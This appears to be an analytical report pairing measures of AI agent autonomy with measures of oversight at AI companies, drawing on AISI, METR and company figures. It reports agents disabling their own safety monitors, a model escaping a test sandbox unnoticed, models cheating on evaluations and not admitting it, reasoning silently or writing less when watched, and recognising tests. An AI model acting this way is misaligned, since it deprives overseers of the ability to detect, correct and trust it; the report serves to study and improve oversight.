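Stopping work on a model sets companies back, though they have given few figures for how much. thezvi describes an earlier case in which OpenAI paused an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, after monitored use revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. A staff member said the pause held back efforts to speed up the company's own research. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessors.

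Anthropic stopped some tests, redesigned others or moved them offline, and shut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards are reliable. These restrictions protect outside websites but make testing less realistic, because an offline copy of the web can't fully reproduce the live sites where the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents happened. While the restrictions last, the companies will learn less about how their agents behave on live sites, even though customers continue to use agents online.

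## Indicators that compare autonomy with oversight

A measure of autonomy needs to be paired with a measure of review, detection or people's ability to stop an agent, because autonomy alone doesn't show whether oversight is keeping up. Suppose a company's agents work ten times as many hours this year as last year. Oversight has kept up if the company also checks ten times as much work and catches the same share of mistakes. But if the agents work the same hours and get better at hiding what they do, oversight has fallen behind even though no measure of autonomy has changed.

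*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the amount of oversight the work needs minus the amount it gets. The paper treats oversight capacity (the expertise, staff time and tools available) separately, because a company can own excellent monitoring tools but decide they cost too much to run.

More autonomy can widen or narrow this gap. Agents produce more work for people to check, and researchers who stop writing code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. But agents also leave fuller records than people do, may eventually make fewer mistakes, and free up staff time for review. Oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much is worthwhile. Chan and colleagues avoid that dispute by asking only whether the need for oversight is rising or falling.

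### Ten pairs of measures

The table pairs ten measures of autonomy or misbehaviour with measures of oversight. Two of the newest values come from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026. Two others come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

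| Pair | Latest public values | Worrying direction | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work and human safety work | OpenAI: 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day in October; safety and alignment work up 77% from January to September | Agent work grows faster and detection gets worse | It leaves out automated monitoring |
| Unassisted task length and detection of bad outcomes | OpenAI: agents complete 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. AISI: Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped a weak test sandbox unnoticed in 45% of attempts | Both rise | The figures cover different models and different work |
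| Irreversible actions and prior approval | Anthropic: 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible; a human seemed involved in 73% of all calls | More irreversible actions, fewer of them approved | People may approve without reading |
| Automatic approval and dangerous commands blocked | Anthropic: automatic approval is the default; its check blocked 89% of planted commands | Automatic approval spreads while the block rate falls | Planted commands may be easier to spot than real mistakes |
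| Code changes and later reversals | He and colleagues: changes per developer doubled; the share later reversed did not rise | Both rise | It counts only faults that somebody noticed |
| Cheating and admission | AISI: all five models tested cheated, and owned up less than half the time | Admissions fall while cheating continues | Better detection makes cheating look more common |
| Unauthorised actions and time to detection | Under a day for OpenAI's two October cases; about eight months for an Anthropic case from January | Delays lengthen | Undetected incidents have no delay to count |
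| Speed of harm and time to stop | Agents reached much of Hugging Face's infrastructure in about a day; OpenAI can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order | Harm arrives before the halt | The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order |
| Unwritten reasoning and what monitors can read | AISI: GPT-6 Astra solves, with no written working, problems that take a strong student 40 minutes; the previous best was 6 | Unwritten reasoning grows and monitors catch less | Maths problems differ from agents' usual work |
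| Pace of AI development and outside evaluators | METR: Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before; six METR staff are due to get access like an employee's | The pace rises and the number of evaluators doesn't | Evaluators with poor access may learn little |

None of these rows settles how autonomy compares with oversight, mainly because the figures for the two rarely cover the same agents over the same months. More seriously, the row on irreversible actions lacks its most important number, the share of those actions that people approved beforehand. At Anthropic's published percentages, a million tool calls would include 8,000 irreversible ones (0.8%) and about 270,000 with no apparent human involvement. Those percentages are equally consistent with people having approved all 8,000 irreversible calls beforehand or none of them.

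### Eleven times the agent time

Agent time at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day between May and October 2026, according to company figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. OpenAI also reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September.

growth in agent time = 5.7 ÷ 0.5 = 11.4

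growth in safety work = 1.77

ratio = 11.4 ÷ 1.77 ≈ 6.4

Agent time appears to have grown more than six times as much as the human work meant to keep agents safe. The summer figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) already show agent time rising steeply, so the increase doesn't depend on one unusual month.

But the ratio compares five months of agent growth with eight months of growth in safety work. At a steady rate, safety work would have grown about 43% in five months, and the ratio would be 8. Safety work grew faster after July, when OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so the five-month increase was probably larger. Comparing equal periods would likely give a ratio of about 6 to 8.

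The units don't match either. Agent time is an average per researcher, while safety work is a total for the company. If, hypothetically, OpenAI's research staff had grown by a fifth over the five months, total agent time would have risen nearly 14-fold.

The ratio changes far more with a different measure of agent work. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that agent output for the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December, according to figures OpenAI published in September. Those dates match the safety figure better, and using this measure gives a ratio of about 70. The amount of oversight needed presumably didn't grow that much, because many tokens go into routine steps that nobody has to check. Measuring agent work in hours has the same weakness, since an agent that watches a training run all day adds a full workday but may leave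 almost nothing to review.

### What the ratio means for the people checking

The size of the increase still matters if people are to read what agents do. Suppose a researcher spends a fifth of an eight-hour day, or 96 minutes, reviewing agents' work. That works out to more than three hours per agent workday when there is half an agent workday to review, but about 17 minutes when there are 5.7. Over 10% of OpenAI's researchers now run at least 16 agents at once, so some have much less time than that for each agent.

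Companies plan to handle this with automated monitoring, in which one AI model reads another's actions and alerts a person when something looks wrong. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that OpenAI's monitoring can use about 20% as much computing as the agents it checks. If OpenAI keeps to that proportion, monitoring will grow with agent work, and so will its cost. At October's median spending of $2,400 per researcher per day, 20% would be $480, and a company in a hurry might be tempted to cut back on monitoring to save money.

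When monitors screen agents' work, safety staff need to keep up only with the share that monitors refer to them. If agents do 11.4 times as much work and safety staff do 1.77 times as much, the staff can keep up as long as that share falls by about 84%. The fall could come from better monitors that raise fewer false alarms or from monitors that miss more problems, and the staff would find their workload equally manageable in both cases.

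Planting known problems among the agents' work and counting how many the monitors catch would show the difference. If OpenAI published that catch rate each month, along with agent hours and the staff hours spent on alerts, these figures together would be a good test of whether oversight is keeping up. The 77% figure can't be used this way, partly because safety and alignment work also includes research on future models, which is unrelated to reviewing today's agents.

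### Metrics for automated AI research

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for companies that are automating their own AI research. Some measure how much of the work AI does, such as the share of research spending that goes to computing. These six relate most directly to oversight.

| Proposed metric | What a company would record | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of oversight | Share of sabotage attempts caught when researchers tell an AI to make them | Doesn't show whether the AI would try it unprompted |
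| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in choices such as launching a training run, and who checked it | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent directing AI and reviewing its output, tracked by software | Misses mental effort and raises privacy concerns |
| Oversight retrospectives | Defects in AI-generated work, how people reviewed it and when they found each defect | Companies may define "defect" and "review" differently |
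| Subversion incidents | Number, severity and context of real attempts to undermine research | Agents may avoid detection |
| Permission lists | Actions that agents may take at each level of human approval | Doesn't show how often agents use the permission |

They recommend that companies begin with the metrics on high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists, which are the easiest to collect. The metrics are also more useful in combination. For example, letting AI influence more of a company's big decisions might not be very dangerous by itself, but it would be worrying if defects in AI-generated work were rising at the same time.

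Oversight retrospectives would probably be the most useful of the six, and Chan and colleagues think they would take the most effort. A company would randomly sample code changes, data analyses and logs of training runs. For each, it would record whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and whether defects turned up during review, afterwards, or only once the work was in use. If the amount of review stays the same and defects become more common, the work needs more oversight than it used to.

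Anyone reading the results would have to account for people reviewing risky work more carefully. Suppose people review 100 risky code changes and leave 900 routine ones unreviewed. Review reduces the number of risky changes with serious defects from 30 to 10, while 27 of the routine changes have serious defects. The defect rate is 10% for reviewed work and 3% for unreviewed work, so a reader could wrongly conclude that review made the code worse. A company could avoid this mistake by choosing some changes at random for extra review.

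Some of the numbers are sensitive because a list of subversion incidents could reveal a security weakness, and figures on high-stakes decisions could reveal a company's strategy. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect these numbers confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. That would protect companies, but a total could hide collapsing oversight at one company if oversight at the others was fine.

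### Reporting to the public

METR has published a proposal for telling the public more about loss-of-control risks at the leading AI companies. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In a March 2025 comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR had already recommended preparing to require reports on large training runs and deployments. It also recommended measuring how far leading developers had automated their research and how much they relied on AI.

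METR has also tried a version of such reporting. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report came with a statement that, apart from the omissions it pointed out, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Requiring such a statement is a modest but valuable rule, because readers who can't check the withheld evidence can at least learn whether the conclusions depend on it.

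The November report on Anthropic shows the limits of that rule, since readers could do little with the warning that much of the best evidence was missing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outside evaluators' access still depends on company policy, and contrasts this with the much stricter independence standards for bank examiners.

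Some in the AI industry support compulsory reporting. OpenAI says governments should require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) describes similar demands from Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Benton also wants companies to report near-misses, which would help a lot because serious incidents are too rare to reveal a trend and near-misses are presumably more common.

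Oversight requires people to carry it out, however, and Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. The assessment of Anthropic took four METR researchers 11 weeks. At that pace, if every leading company wanted an assessment each quarter, each company would occupy a team of four for 44 weeks a year.

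### Monitors are missing more

AISI's December findings are the best public evidence that oversight is becoming harder. AISI calls an agent monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the findings, reports that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

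凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) describes the main experiments, including one in which researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox (an environment that restricts what an agent can reach) while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%.

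AISI's 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The model tested was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

The 45% is a share of all attempts, not of successful escapes, so it depends on both how often the model got out and how often the monitor missed it. If the model got out in 60% of its attempts, the monitor missed three-quarters of the escapes, and if it got out in 90%, the monitor missed half. The rise from below 15% could therefore come from models getting better at escaping, monitors getting worse at noticing, or both, and these problems need different fixes.

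In the same experiment, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. A stronger sandbox would stop simple escapes and force any agent still trying to escape to take more complex actions, which a monitor is likely to notice.

AISI also measured how hard a problem a model can solve without writing down its reasoning. This matters because monitors often read an agent's written reasoning to learn what it intends. Without writing any down, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Serious sabotage over many hours probably still needs far more planning than that, and AISI thinks monitoring remains useful when misbehaviour takes long reasoning or is hard to hide. But the nearly sevenfold increase suggests that monitoring written reasoning could quickly become less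 effective.

Models have also become better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. No one knows how often they would do this without instructions. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they have information that they are being monitored.

However, OpenAI's agents reasoned openly even when they tried to tamper with records of their own work, and METR found no evidence that any had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. So monitors can still read much of what agents intend, but AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

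### When agents know about the test

In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Good behaviour in the test is therefore weaker evidence about behaviour at work, though this doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it considered the possibility. Planted problems have the same weakness if agents can recognise them.

According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic also accepts in its risk report that its models may understand their tests and monitoring better than researchers believe. It has started building test scenarios from records of real internal work, which should make them harder to recognise as tests, but it doesn't rely on realism alone.

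Asking agents what they did cannot replace monitoring them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes an AISI experiment in which five leading models each did 475 test runs. All five cheated, and when AISI asked them about it, they identified the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. Some wrote almost no reasoning for the step where they cheated, while others reasoned about whether it was cheating and did it anyway.

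More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, and AISI thinks training affects cheating more than capability does, so better agents don't automatically need closer supervision. But a constant rate of cheating still produces 11 times as many cases if agents do 11 times as much work. AISI treats its count of detected cases as a lower bound, and tested its monitor on examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases the monitor missed. Every company that publishes a count of misbehaviour should do the same.

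### METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. METR reviewed part of the report and published its review on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mostly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggests.

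Limited capability is the least durable reason for calling a risk low. If METR is right in estimating that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, this main argument for safety is weakening faster than before, and the company would have to replace it with better monitoring or better evidence of alignment. As an indicator, a forecaster could track how much of each safety case rests on what the models can't do.

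METR had raised a similar problem before. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. An unsupported conclusion can still be true, as METR's October review illustrates, but twice in a year Anthropic was more confident than its written case for safety justified.

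Anthropic also disclosed in its August report that a classifier guarding against chemical and biological misuse had an 11-month gap, which the company had failed to notice earlier (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Most of the pairs in the table depend on the monitor being switched on, so companies should measure how much agent activity their monitors cover and how quickly someone notices when coverage lapses.

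The same problem affects searches for old incidents. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, and it later expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts. A bigger search is a sign of better oversight, even if it finds more incidents.

OpenAI's monitoring has had weaknesses too. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several during the summer. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the fixes.

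### Signs that oversight is adapting

He et al. followed 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, but the share that developers later reversed didn't rise. One would expect that share to rise if reviewers had been overwhelmed and let more bad changes through.

This is evidence that review can keep up with a large increase in output, but the evidence arrives late, since a subtle security flaw may go unnoticed for a year before anyone reverses the change that introduced it. Even if the share of bad changes stays constant, their number doubles when output doubles. If 20 of 1,000 changes needed reversing before, 40 of 2,000 do now, and the firm needs enough people to deal with all 40.

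The study covers a doubling of output, which is much smaller than the elevenfold increase at OpenAI, so it can't show how review would change at that scale. Review that worked at twice the volume may fail when agents produce 11 times as much work, or AI tools may be doing most of the reviewing by then.

At OpenAI, the clearest improvement is in stopping agents. A central system can now halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. That would have been very useful in July, when hundreds of agents took part in one attack. But the full delay is

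time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + 35 seconds

In the two October cases where agents weakened OpenAI's monitoring, people noticed within a day. If noticing takes six hours and deciding to halt the agent takes one, cutting the halt itself from ten minutes to 35 seconds shortens the total by about 2%. The halt system becomes far more valuable if an automated monitor can trigger it, though how much more depends on how much the monitor catches. A program that an agent has already started may keep running after the model's output stops, unless the halt system shuts down the program too.

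OpenAI cuts training runs off from the live internet and has its strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment. A new model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. These changes reduce the need for quick detection, and they count as adaptation even though they don't appear in any ratio of agent work to human work.

The evidence that oversight is under strain and the evidence that it is adapting mostly concern different dangers. The study of code changes concerns ordinary mistakes, which AI reviewers and automated tests can help people find. AISI's experiments concern agents that try to misbehave without being caught. It's quite plausible that companies are keeping up with ordinary mistakes but falling behind on hidden misbehaviour, and the December results make this more likely than it looked a year ago. The catch rate on hidden misbehaviour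 deserves more attention than the number of safety staff, which can keep growing while monitors get worse.

### Do teams of agents check each other?

When people can't review everything, one option is to have agents review one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else when others are around. Agents in teams checked less, and when they found a problem they were more likely to ignore it or pass it on.

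Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If one careful agent misses 20% of problems, two equally careful agents that miss problems independently would together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is there and misses 60%, together they would miss 36%, which is worse than one careful agent alone, even though a company that counted checks would record twice as much oversight.

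Giving agents more chances to talk, through group chats or mutual critique, had mixed results. Teams became safer when one agent served as safety lead, or when a coordinator published a safety specification for the others to follow. Both remedies make clear who is responsible for dealing with a problem.

This result and the finding by Kim and colleagues that teams whose agents checked each other made fewer factual errors can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Correcting a wrong number is part of the task and improves the team's answer, whereas raising a safety problem may slow or stop the task. Agents with a strong drive to finish therefore have less reason to raise safety problems, and a critic with the same training as the agent it criticises may miss the same problems.

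A safety lead is still an agent, so it can fail in the same ways as the rest of the team. In one of OpenAI's October cases, the team left the monitor out even though an agent had warned against disabling it. Oversight depends on whether a problem reaches a person who can act on it. A company could plant the same problem in a job for one agent, a team of four and a team of 16, and publish the share of runs in which a person hears about it. If that share falls as teams grow, a shift towards bigger teams would weaken oversight even if each agent was as safe as before.
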